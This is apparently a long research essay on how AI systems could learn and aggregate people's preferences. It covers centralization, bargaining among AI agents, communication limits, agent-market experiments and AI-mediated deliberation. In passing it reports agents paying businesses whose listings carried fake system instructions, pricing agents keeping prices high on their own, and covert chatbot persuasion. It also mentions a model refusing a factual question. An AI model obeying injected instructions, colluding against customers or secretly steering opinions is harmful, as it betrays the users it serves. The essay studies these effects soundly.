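Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the people on the spot. Their model asks who should own a firm's assets, such as the ovens in a café chain. Headquarters and two local managers each invest effort that no contract can specify. They then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each of them what they add, averaged over every order in which the three could join. A manager who owns her ovens could earn something without headquarters, which improves her bargaining position and gives her more reason to invest effort.

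The comparison depends mainly on two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times more productive a manager's investment becomes when headquarters directs both cafés' assets together. The second, α, is the share of her investment's value that she could obtain on her own. She joins before headquarters in half of the possible orders, and joins headquarters alone in a sixth. If her investment is worth 1 when she works with headquarters and only her own café's assets, these cases give her an incentive of λ/6 when headquarters owns everything and 1/6 + α/2 when she owns her own assets. In the remaining third of orders she joins last, and ownership makes no difference. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to invest if

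λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest under central ownership, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more efficient. If a manager alone could obtain a fifth of the value, the condition holds once coordination raises productivity by more than 60 percent. Central ownership can also be more efficient when the condition fails, for example if headquarters' own investment is especially valuable.

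The result changes if the ovens are useless without local knowledge that only the manager can hold. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning them, and local ownership is always better. This is how Brynjolfsson and Hitzig express Hayek's argument, and they think AI undermines it in two ways. The first is codification, in which sales records, sensors and machine learning turn what a manager knows into data that headquarters can own along with the ovens, so the original condition applies again.

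The second channel is processing capacity. If there are N cafés and headquarters can coordinate only C of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/C) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, the condition requires λ to exceed about 6 if headquarters can handle 20 cafés, but only 1.2 if it can handle them all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retail. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies was already using a computer system to tell stores when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

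The model shows what follows once knowledge is codified, but it assumes the codification step, which is what communication bounds are about. It also concerns firms, so applying it to preference learning is only an analogy. A chatbot that answers each user separately usually has nothing to coordinate, so λ is 1 and the condition can't hold. Central ownership would then be justified only if the value of headquarters' own investment made up for any drop in the managers'.

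Codified knowledge can also move from headquarters to local businesses. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains for example, is at headquarters. A restaurant owner with good AI might forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this possibility but reply that centralization still prevails when the gains from coordination are large. The disagreement is mostly about the size of λ, which neither side measures.

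### Knowledge that appears only in choosing

Hayek's defenders object that some knowledge never becomes data. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, a direct reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a borrower asks for more time, but couldn't list the cues she is responding to. The essay admits that people once said the same about driving, which machines have since learned, but argues that driving is mostly physical while the bank manager is interpreting another person. This distinction is weak because it depends on what AI cannot do yet. A model also doesn't need the manager to explain her judgment if it can learn from recordings of meetings and data on which loans went bad.

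A stronger objection is that a preference may not exist until someone has to choose. In Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, the economist Lynne Kiesling asks what you would pay for a can of sparkling water. Most people couldn't say until they were at an airport with a free drinking fountain nearby, or had just walked five miles on a hot day. Cosmos Institute adds that new products create preferences. Sony's market research found no demand for a portable tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder still launched the Walkman.

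If this is right, it counts against surveys and ballots as much as against prediction, because people can't report a preference they don't have yet. The lower bounds don't settle the matter, since they assume that everyone has a fixed valuation before the protocol starts. The objection rules out collecting preferences once, in the abstract, and then relying on the record, but it doesn't require a market. A developer can show users two finished responses and let them choose, or release a feature and see who keeps using it. Sony was itself a large company that learned what people wanted by selling them something.

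Records also go out of date. Caton (2025), in *Hayek and the Machines*, notes that the people in Hayek's theory learn, so their preferences change. In the retest data, 39 percent of the variance in people's deviations from the average had not persisted after four weeks, although some of that reflects careless answering rather than a change of mind.

### People whom the prediction misses

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that predictions work less well for people with very unusual preferences. They expect the problem to shrink as AI systems gather more data on rare cases and learn to generalize from fewer examples. Peng and colleagues found that predictions tended to be less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or political views far from the centre. The predictions also varied less than real answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes, so people with unusual views tended to look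 more ordinary than they were.

Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose the assistant with 1,024 candidate answers guesses correctly for 94 percent of ordinary users but only 10 percent of unusual ones, who make up 5 percent of the population. Its overall accuracy is still about 90 percent. If it acts on its guesses without asking, nine in ten unusual users get the wrong answer. If it asks everyone to confirm, everyone gets the answer they want, but while ordinary users send only 1.6 bits on average, unusual users send ten, about as many as they would have sent without the model.

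## Markets and bargaining among AI agents

A model that can predict what one person wants could also bargain for that person. Several recent proposals would give everyone such an agent and let the agents settle conflicts among themselves, so nobody has to collect everyone's preferences in one place. How much communication this saves depends mostly on what the agents bargain over.

### What each agent knows and sends

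Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and his neighbours could agree on a payment that left both sides better off, without regulation. In practice, it costs too much to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, thinks AI agents could remove most of these costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to reduce them greatly.

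In one of Krier's examples, a resident's agent takes her child's asthma into account when it sets a price for letting a diesel truck into her street, but it shares only the price. The neighbours' agents do the same. The truck's agent compares the total with the cost of another route, then either pays or reroutes the truck. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the other agents drop their prices to clear the road.

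Three layers of rules govern these agents. The law comes first, because legislatures and courts have to decide whether residents start with a right to clean air or drivers with a right to pollute, and the state has to enforce the contracts. The company that supplies an agent adds its own terms, and the user decides the rest. Krier would settle commercial questions such as delivery routes with money, and questions such as the character of a neighbourhood with equal votes.

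In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which agents would spend on shared resources such as computing power, datasets and places in a queue. If two agents want the same holiday accommodation, one can give way in return for currency and spend it on something its user wants more. Limits on exchanging this currency for ordinary money could help keep a crash among fast-trading agents from spreading to the rest of the economy.

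*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) draws on some of the same economics but puts the market inside a single AI system. Five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, compete for computing resources. The designer chooses the modules and the terms of competition so that behaving well is the best strategy for each one. The design might help a system keep to its rules, but because no module represents a user, the designer can't learn from it which rules people want.

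| Proposal | What each agent knows | What it sends | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krier | One user's preferences and circumstances | Prices, conditions and votes | The state, then the provider, then the user |
| Tomašev and colleagues | One user's goals and budget | Bids for shared resources | The market's designers and regulators |
| Chai | Its own function within one system | Demands for computing resources | The system's designer |

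### Faster messages, longer valuations

A market for computing time needs only one price for each kind of resource if the value users place on extra hours doesn't depend on what else they get. If users need particular combinations, the market may need a price for every bundle, in which case it requires as much communication as any other method.

Agents can send messages faster than people. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* puts human language at roughly forty bits per second. The earlier example of two people dividing 30 items required 155 million bits, which agents could send over a gigabit connection in about a sixth of a second. But each extra item roughly doubles the number of bits, so with 60 items the agents would need nearly four years.

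An agent also has to know the values before it can send them, and no user can say what 155 million bundles are worth to him. The agent would have to guess most of the values, and the accuracy of its bids would depend on those guesses. Krier's agents would make bargaining easier, but they would still have to work out what a user wants in situations he has never considered.

### A different price for each person

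Clean air on a street and the shared policy of an AI system are both public goods. Economists have a price system for such goods, called Lindahl prices after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. In an ordinary market, people buy different amounts at the same price, but everyone gets the same amount of a public good. Lindahl prices therefore differ from person to person, and are set so that each person wants that shared amount at his own price. They are the supporting prices of Nisan and Segal's theorem, applied to a shared outcome.

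Suppose a developer could check a system's answers for factual errors at a cost of $9 a month. The three users who share the system value the checks at $6, $4 and $2, a total of $12, so the checks are worth adding. Prices of $4.50, $3 and $1.50 cover the cost and leave everyone better off. But if the first user says he values the checks at only $3, the stated values still add up to $9, so the developer adds the checks and charges him $3. If all three users understate their values like this, the total falls below $9 and nobody gets the checks.

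Someone who understates the value of a private good risks losing it to another buyer, but someone who understates the value of a public good still gets it as long as the others pay. VCG payments would remove the reason to lie, but here they come to $3, $1 and $0, which leaves $5 of the cost uncovered. The number of prices is also a problem, because with thirty interacting rules of conduct, each user would need a price for each of a billion policies.

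Krier's street has the same problem in reverse, because residents gain by overstating the harm. Suppose a truck's fumes do 10 cents of harm to each of 50 households, and a detour would cost the driver $8. The driver should pay the households $5 and drive through. If one household asks for $1 instead, the total rises to only $5.90, so the driver still pays. If every household asks for $1, the total is $50, and the driver takes the $8 detour to avoid $5 of harm.

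Krier anticipates such tactics. When a builder wants the consent of a whole neighbourhood, the homeowners could form a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, software turns these figures into a single offer, and everyone receives the same price. Krier argues that overstating one's minimum then only risks losing the deal.

That depends on how the software sets the price. If the price is the highest figure anyone entered, the owner who entered it can get paid more by entering a higher one. If the builder's offer is fixed in advance and divided equally, nobody gains by lying, but good projects can fail. Suppose a builder offers $200,000 to 100 owners, of whom 99 want $1,000 each and one wants $50,000. The offer exceeds the $149,000 they want in total, but an equal share is only $2,000, so the last owner refuses.

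Another of Krier's remedies is to tax people on the price they name. If anyone may buy at that price, an owner does best by naming their true value only when the tax rate equals the chance of a sale at that price. If the chance is lower than the tax rate, the owner does better by naming a price below their true value.

### How long agents take to settle

Even agents that bargain honestly may take a long time to reach a stable outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only his own action. Hart and Mansour asked how many bits players must exchange to find a Nash equilibrium if each starts knowing only his own payoffs (*The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, 2007; later expanded as *How long to equilibrium?*, 2010).

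Suppose 30 agents each choose 0 or 1, which gives about a billion combinations. The agents form two teams, and each team has a private list of combinations at which all its members get their highest payoff. At any other combination, two members of the team play a game in which one wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them always wants to switch. The agents can therefore settle only on a combination that is on both lists. Finding out whether one exists takes more than a billion bits in the worst case, or about 36 million rounds if each agent sends one bit per round.

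If agents may choose their actions at random, an equilibrium always exists, but the communication needed to find one still grows exponentially with the number of agents. An approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a little by switching, can be described briefly, but Hart and Mansour left open whether players can find one with little communication. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) that in general they cannot. For two players with m actions each, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least as fast as some fixed power of m. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) raised this lower bound to almost m², about as many bits as one player would need to report all his payoffs. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* points out a consequence for players who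 adjust to each other knowing only their own payoffs: no such process can quickly reach an approximate equilibrium in every large game.

These results allow an agent's payoff to depend in any way on what all the others do. If it depends on only five others, each agent has just 64 payoffs, and 30 agents can report them all in under 2,000 numbers. The case of an agent that responds only to prices is even simpler. The bounds are a serious obstacle mainly when each agent's payoff depends on what many others do.

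Krier expects agents to reach a correlated equilibrium, in which players act on shared signals, as drivers do at a traffic light. Hart and Mansour's work supports this expectation because the communication needed to find such an equilibrium grows only polynomially with the number of players. To find it, every agent runs the same calculation and broadcasts its expected payoff at each step.

A correlated equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. Suppose each of two factories saves $3 by polluting but does $5 of harm to the other. Each factory gains by polluting whatever the other does, so neither would follow a signal to stop. They need an enforceable contract, and negotiating its terms brings back the difficulties of bargaining.

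### A tally that keeps traders honest

*Market tallies* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that a public announcement of a few bits can support efficient trade, however many people take part. Each seller has one item of private quality, and each buyer wants one item and has a private type that determines what they would pay. Each quality and each type has a number, starting from 0. Before anyone reports their quality or type, an independent certifier adds up everyone's true numbers, divides the total by the number of qualities or types, whichever is larger, and announces the remainder.

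With three qualities and two buyer types, the announcement is always 0, 1 or 2. Suppose the true total is 16, so the certifier announces 1, the remainder after dividing by 3. If a seller of quality 0 claims to have quality 2, the reports add up to 18, which leaves a remainder of 0. The centre sees the mismatch and cancels all trade, so the seller gains nothing by lying. Vaccari proves that no smaller set of possible announcements would catch every lie by a single person.

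This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because it counts only the public announcement. Everyone still reports a type, but these reports are also short because types come from a short list. The certifier also needs evidence from outside the reports, such as a registry or an audit. That is plausible for used cars, but there is no registry of how much users like warm replies. Two sellers can leave the tally unchanged by shifting their reports in opposite directions, and a single saboteur can stop everyone from trading. The tally also doesn't show buyers which seller to approach. Vaccari adds posted prices and a clearing rule for that, since otherwise many buyers might choose the same seller.

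### Trials of agent markets

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 customer agents looked for restaurant meals or building work among 300 businesses, which also had agents. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the usual price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing.

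When a search tool gave each customer agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare for customers. Welfare was lower when the agents wrote their own searches. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 also reduced welfare, by 4 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents accepted the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time, so a business could gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better deal. Some models, including GPT-4o, often sent all their payments to businesses whose descriptions contained fake system instructions, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every attempt at manipulation.

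In theory this should be an easy market. Orders are small and customers hardly compete, so the problem splits into 100 separate searches. The losses came mainly from agents choosing badly, which better models might fix but more communication would not.

Auction experiments also suggest that errors depend on the model. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) picked four older models that still make mistakes and had them bid in sealed auctions where bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. On average, the models bid between $0.50 and $5.30 too little for items worth up to $49. When the price rose step by step and the models only had to say whether to stay in, the average error fell to between $0.10 and $1.20. More capable models were already close to honest bidding. In a similar test, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found that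 one model bid its exact value in every trial and another in only 3.3 percent of them. Agents may therefore bid untruthfully even when the auction rewards honesty, though in this test the best bidder still won each time.

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and bargained without further instructions. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

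In parallel markets, some people had a weaker model bargaining for them without knowing it. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more than the weaker one and bought it for $2.45 less, with a median price of $12. It also completed about two more deals per person. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the gaps could be larger in a market of companies trying to exploit weak agents.

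In June 2026, organizers gave 239 agents to residents of a month-long temporary village in California. According to Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, the agents found 9,688 possible introductions, showed people 572 of them, and started 147 conversations. For the accepted introductions, the agents negotiated in a median of 4.9 seconds, while getting both people to agree took 20 hours. Some residents found they had too many promising people to meet, and the agents used up their shared computing credits.

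The village also let agents divide a $10,000 community fund. Each agent estimated how much value further funding would add, and an algorithm combined these estimates to allocate the money in ten rounds of $1,000. The trial tested how agents choose public goods, but they faced no penalty for exaggerating, and people did not confirm the result. There was also no comparison group, so the trial can't show whether residents would have done better by voting themselves.

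### When competing providers serve a user

Krier expects users to abandon agents that serve them badly. Natalie Collina and colleagues proved a version of this idea in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025). In their model, a user takes advice from several AI providers, none of which fully shares her aims. If her interests are close to a weighted average of the providers' interests, competition can serve her almost as well as a perfectly aligned adviser would.

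Suppose product A is worth 4 to the user and product B is worth 10. Provider A counts her benefit but adds 8 if she buys A and subtracts 8 if she buys B. Provider B has the opposite bias, so the two biases cancel out on average. Provider A would like to hide that product B is better for her, but provider B gains by telling her. More generally, if the user does worse than she could, the weighted average of the providers' payoffs is also lower than it could be. At least one provider would therefore gain by informing her, if it has the information she needs.

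This fails if the providers collude or all have the same bias. If each earns a commission on any sale, for example, none has a reason to tell her to buy nothing. In one version of the theorem, the user tries out the providers and keeps the best one, but many participants in Project Deal could not tell which agent had served them better. Independent tests of agents might help more than many providers whose quality users can't judge.

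### Wealth, collusion and harm to others

Markets weigh people's preferences by how much they will pay, which depends on their wealth. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs the cash, and suggests giving everyone vouchers or computing credits. Tomašev and colleagues go further and propose equal budgets. If everyone has the same amount of currency and faces the same prices, nobody should envy another person's purchases, because they could have bought the same things. But if two users would each spend their whole budget on the same slot, no price leaves exactly one buyer, because either both can afford it or neither can. Users with better agents will also get more for the same amount of currency.

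Even so, a fixed budget discourages exaggeration, because an agent that bids too much for one thing has less to spend on others. With preference labels, a labeller can exaggerate every preference without giving anything up. For scarce private resources, equal budgets therefore seem better than pooled comparisons for finding out how much people care.

Easier coordination helps cartels as much as it helps their victims. Krier imagines 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition to demand a single price from a polluting factory. Landlords or delivery firms could use the same technology to coordinate against their customers, and some pricing agents already keep prices high without instructions to do so.

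A central developer's mistakes can affect every user at once. Krier argues that millions of separate agents are safer because people can learn from many small failures. But he also expects many of these agents to be based on a few shared models, and in Project Deal, Claude represented both sides of every trade. An error in a shared model could affect the whole market, even if no central authority made the decisions.

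Deals can also harm people who take no part in them, and Coasean bargaining works badly when nobody knows the size of the harm. *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) proposes payments that don't require people to disclose what they know. Each participant pays or receives money according to how far their activity differs from the average, at a rate tied to publicly observed results. For example, a haulier might pay for driving more than average, at a rate that depends on measured air pollution.

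Krier accepts that no payment scheme can deal with someone who wants to release a pathogen, and leaves such cases to the law. Every agent would then have to refuse certain requests, whoever its user is. The list of forbidden requests is a shared policy, and a market is no better at choosing it than a developer or legislature that asks people directly.

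## Deliberation and layered designs

When the same list of forbidden requests applies to everyone, deliberation is one way to find out which list people would accept. People write down their opinions and reasons, a mediator proposes statements that might suit them, and they react to the proposals. This is an interactive protocol, but its messages are free text, and people's preferences may change during the process.

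### Which preferences count

The lower bounds assume that each person has a valuation before the first message and that the outcome is judged by that valuation. If a developer judges a deliberation by the preferences people started with, the bounds that cover every protocol apply in full, because a discussion is a protocol. If the developer judges it by the preferences people end with, the bounds may not hold, because the discussion could turn a hard profile into an easy one.

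Suppose ten people each favour a different one of 1,000 policies, and a mediator persuades them all to prefer policy 1. The result is perfect judged by their final preferences, and they hardly had to say anything. But the mediator could have picked policy 1 before hearing them, so approval at the end doesn't prove that a protocol has learned what people want.

People can also change their minds about a policy without changing what they care about. Someone might oppose letting an assistant give drug dosages until a nurse explains how often carers need them at night. Here the discussion supplies facts, and exchanging facts adds to the communication required, even between people who share a goal.

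According to *Language, agency, and deliberation*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that democratic legitimacy depends on preferences changing through exchange among equals, rather than on adding up preferences formed in advance. That is a reason to count the preferences people hold after deliberating, provided they deliberated as equals. This condition may not hold when a mediator knows far more than anyone else in the discussion.

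### What small groups add to a vote

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel, and a short conversation can recover some of that information. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (Goel, Goyal and Munagala, 2025) works out how much this helps in metric voting, where people prefer the alternatives nearest to them.

In the earlier tied vote, half the voters are at B and the other half are midway between A and B but rank A first, so B is clearly the better choice. Suppose random groups of three now discuss the choice, and each picks the alternative with the smaller total distance to its members. The voters in the middle hardly care, so a group picks B if even one member is at B. Seven in eight groups do, so B wins easily.

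In the full protocol, many random groups each compare two alternatives, and the alternative that beats the most others wins. With groups of three, Goel and colleagues prove a distortion of at most 2.78, below the 3 that no deterministic rule based on individual rankings can beat. They also study a model in which each side of a group prevails with probability equal to its share of the group's total strength of preference. Groups of four then guarantee 1.91, while no randomized rule based on individual rankings can guarantee less than 2.11. Large enough groups bring the distortion arbitrarily close to 1, and the group size needed doesn't depend on the number of alternatives.

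The theorem requires each group to compare alternatives in pairs. Suppose one common policy is at distance just over 1 from everybody, and every possible group of three also has a policy tailored to it, at distance 1 from its members and 3 from everyone else. If groups may choose freely, each picks its own tailored policy, and the winner is nearly three times as far from the average person as the common policy. If random groups instead compare the common policy with a tailored one, hardly any group contains a person the tailored policy was made for, so the common policy wins.

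These guarantees don't contradict the voting bounds, which cover rules that use only individual rankings. Each comparison produces one bit, but Goel and colleagues don't count the communication members need beforehand to tell each other how much they care. They also assume that the group weighs those feelings accurately, although weighing them gives members a reason to exaggerate. When the outcome depends less on how strongly members feel, the guarantee weakens towards that of choosing a random voter's favourite.

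### Statements nobody has written yet

Goel's groups need a list of alternatives, but the position that suits people best may be one that nobody has put into words. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write new statements. They ask it two kinds of question:

- **Discriminative query:** how highly would this person rate this statement?
- **Generative query:** of all possible statements, which one would some r members of this group all rate most highly?

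Suppose 100 people have described their opinions in their own words, and a program must produce five statements that represent them. The program asks for the statement that any group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible, adds it to the list, and sets aside the 20 who like it most. It repeats this with the remaining 80, and so on until it has five statements. This takes five generative queries and 300 discriminative ones.

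If the model answers correctly, the list satisfies what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. Whenever 20 people would all give some possible statement at least a 5, at least one of them ends up with a statement he rates 5 or higher, though the other 19 might not. When the program chooses a statement for the first of the 20 to be set aside, all 20 are still present, so it can find a statement that 20 people rate 5 or higher. That first person is among the 20 who like the chosen statement most, so he rates it at least 5.

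For the participants this is a one-shot report, since they write their answers once. The difficulty is on the developer's side, because a language model can read only so much text at a time. If a generative query can cover at most an eighth of the N people, guaranteeing representation with k statements takes at least

(2/k) × e^(N/12k) queries.

For 1,000 people and five statements, that is about seven million. The hard case again involves statements tailored to please exactly the people in the query, which make the statements with wide support hard to find.

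Fish and colleagues doubt that real opinions are so unstructured. If people and statements are points in three-dimensional space, and people prefer nearby statements, random samples of a fixed size are enough however large the population is. For five statements and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the samples need about 12,000 people, multiplied by an unknown constant. The spatial structure removes the exponential growth, but the samples are still large for one query.

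Real models also make mistakes. Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o people's survey answers about abortion and asked it to predict their ratings of other statements on a seven-point scale. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average, and it correctly ordered 87 percent of pairs with different ratings. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) proves how such errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose predicted ratings are never off by more than one point, and generated statements always get at least 80 percent of the support they could have had. The guarantee then protects groups of 25 instead of 20, and the protected member may get a statement up to two points worse than the one the group wanted. No procedure can avoid this two-point loss in the worst case.

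In a pilot on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, Fish and colleagues condensed the opinions of 100 US residents into five statements. Of another 100 residents, 93 said that one of the five captured their view mostly or perfectly. Vague statements might also do well on such a test, so a comparison is useful. Boehmer and colleagues compared their method's lists of statements with lists that GPT-4o wrote knowing only the topic. On a scale from 1 to 6, their lists averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 on four datasets, and the topic-only lists between 2.5 and 3.2. However, GPT-4o also gave these scores, rather than the people whose views the lists were meant to capture.

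### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment with a mediating model, with 5,734 participants in Britain. The system, called the Habermas Machine, usually worked with groups of five, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote an opinion, 65 words long on average. One language model drafted candidate group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in an election and showed the group the leading statements. The members then ranked these themselves and criticized the winner, and the system wrote a revised set for a final vote. Each question took about 15 minutes.

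In each of 75 groups, Tessler and colleagues also paid one participant a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. These mediators were not professionals, so the more useful finding may be that criticism improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in about two thirds of cases, and a separate test showed that this was not merely because it came later.

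People's opinions changed too. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. Agreement grew by about eight percentage points, but it did not grow in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. People holding the minority view made up 29 percent of participants on average, and their views had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones.

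None of this work trained a chatbot to behave differently, and a developer could not always work out what to do from a popular statement. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, which is a good result for a discussion but leaves the policy undecided.

For larger populations, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, then among the ten resulting clusters. Participants could check the statement at every stage, but a series of small majorities can still produce a final statement that most residents don't support. If each of the three stages satisfied only six in ten, the final statement might have the support of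 only 216 of the 1,000 residents. Nobody has yet shown how often this happens.

Reading and replying also take time, which *Habermolt* (2026) identifies as the main limit on participation. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Like bargaining agents, these representatives would have to guess what people would say about proposals they have never seen.

### Public input that reached a model

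Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, went as far as training a chatbot on rules from 1,002 US adults, who proposed rules and voted on each other's proposals. Removing duplicates and unusable entries left 275 statements. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other that did. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other would score 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723.

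The researchers turned the winning statements into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses during training to choose between possible responses. They then trained one model with this public constitution and another with the constitution Anthropic had written for its Claude models, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas.

The public's model showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did equally well at mathematics and language understanding. It was also more willing to answer questions that evidence could settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. It declined to answer questions about political opinions more often than the other model did. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure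 of how closely either model followed its principles. People had also voted on each principle separately, so the votes didn't establish what the model should do when two principles conflicted.

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted some of them after an internal review. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they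 had meant, and it did not report any measurement of how its models' behaviour changed.

| Trial | What each person sent | What it fed into |
|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | About 65 words per question, plus rankings and a critique | Group statements only |
| Huang and colleagues | 34 votes on average, at most about 54 bits, plus any proposals | The constitution of a research model |
| OpenAI | Up to 20 rankings of four responses, about 92 bits, plus written reasons | Changes to the Model Spec |

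In the same survey, participants rated and wrote criteria for a good response. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts. Some contradicted each other; for a question about polygyny in Senegal, one asked the model to leave out religious commentary and another asked it to include the Islamic context. *CoVal* also includes a short version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt. In a new test with 982 people, both versions predicted a person's choice between two responses a little over 60 percent of the time, and the crowd's ordering for about three quarters of pairs. Dropping the conflicting criteria therefore made almost no difference to how well the crowd's ordering could be predicted, but it removed the evidence of who disagreed.

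### When the mediator steers

A mediating model can influence a group through the words it chooses and the compromises it never proposes. Tessler and colleagues saw this possibility in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, where separate groups moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 percent. Good arguments could have caused these shifts, but so could a slant in the model that wrote every group's statements.

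They tested for slant by checking whether people moved further towards a position when more of the statements favoured it, and found no significant relationship. They also found similar convergence when the human mediators wrote the winning statement. These results are reassuring about large biases, but the first test compares groups that all had the same mediator, so it could miss a slant common to all of them. Giving randomly chosen groups mediators from different developers would be a better test.

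Language models can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The canvassers moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI moved them by 5.9 points more. The AI also raised more money for charity, apparently partly by giving concrete facts about what donations achieve.

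Hidden persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot covertly argue against people's views on universal basic income. After eight weeks, opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, with a margin of error that reached down to zero. A single open conversation moved them about ten times as far. Still, if opinions follow a normal distribution and the public is evenly divided, shifting everyone 0.034 standard deviations in the same direction would move about 1.4 percent of people from one side to the other, which could decide a close vote.

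Neither experiment closely matches a biased mediator, which people would listen to openly and believe to be neutral. The risk probably depends on what the mediator is allowed to do. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that only suggested how to phrase messages in heated political conversations. It improved the conversations without changing people's policy positions. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 review that one-to-one coaching carries more risk of manipulation, and suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them.

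*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas did not want discussion to aim at consensus. A developer can partly meet this objection by asking for several statements that represent different groups, as Fish and colleagues do. But if the assistant can follow only one rule, somebody still has to choose among the statements.

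### Deciding less together

The aggregate question gets smaller if people decide only a few rules together and leave the rest to groups or individual users. Suppose an assistant has thirty yes-or-no rules that may interact. Five must be the same for everyone, ten can differ between groups such as schools or companies, and fifteen affect only the user. The table uses eight bits for each rough value.

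| Who decides | Rules | Possible combinations | What each person sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 5 | 32 | 32 values, 256 bits |
| Each group | 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 values, about 8,200 bits |
| Each user | 15 | 32,768 | The user's favourite, 15 bits |
| Everyone together, with no layers | 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 8.6 billion bits |

With layers, each person sends about one kilobyte instead of one gigabyte. This works even if the shared and personal rules interact, because users can value each of the 32 shared policies by assuming they will then pick the personal settings that suit them best. Interactions with the group's rules are harder to handle, since users have to predict what their group will choose under each shared policy. Users also have to find their own favourite among 32,768 combinations, though they can do this by trying settings and changing them.

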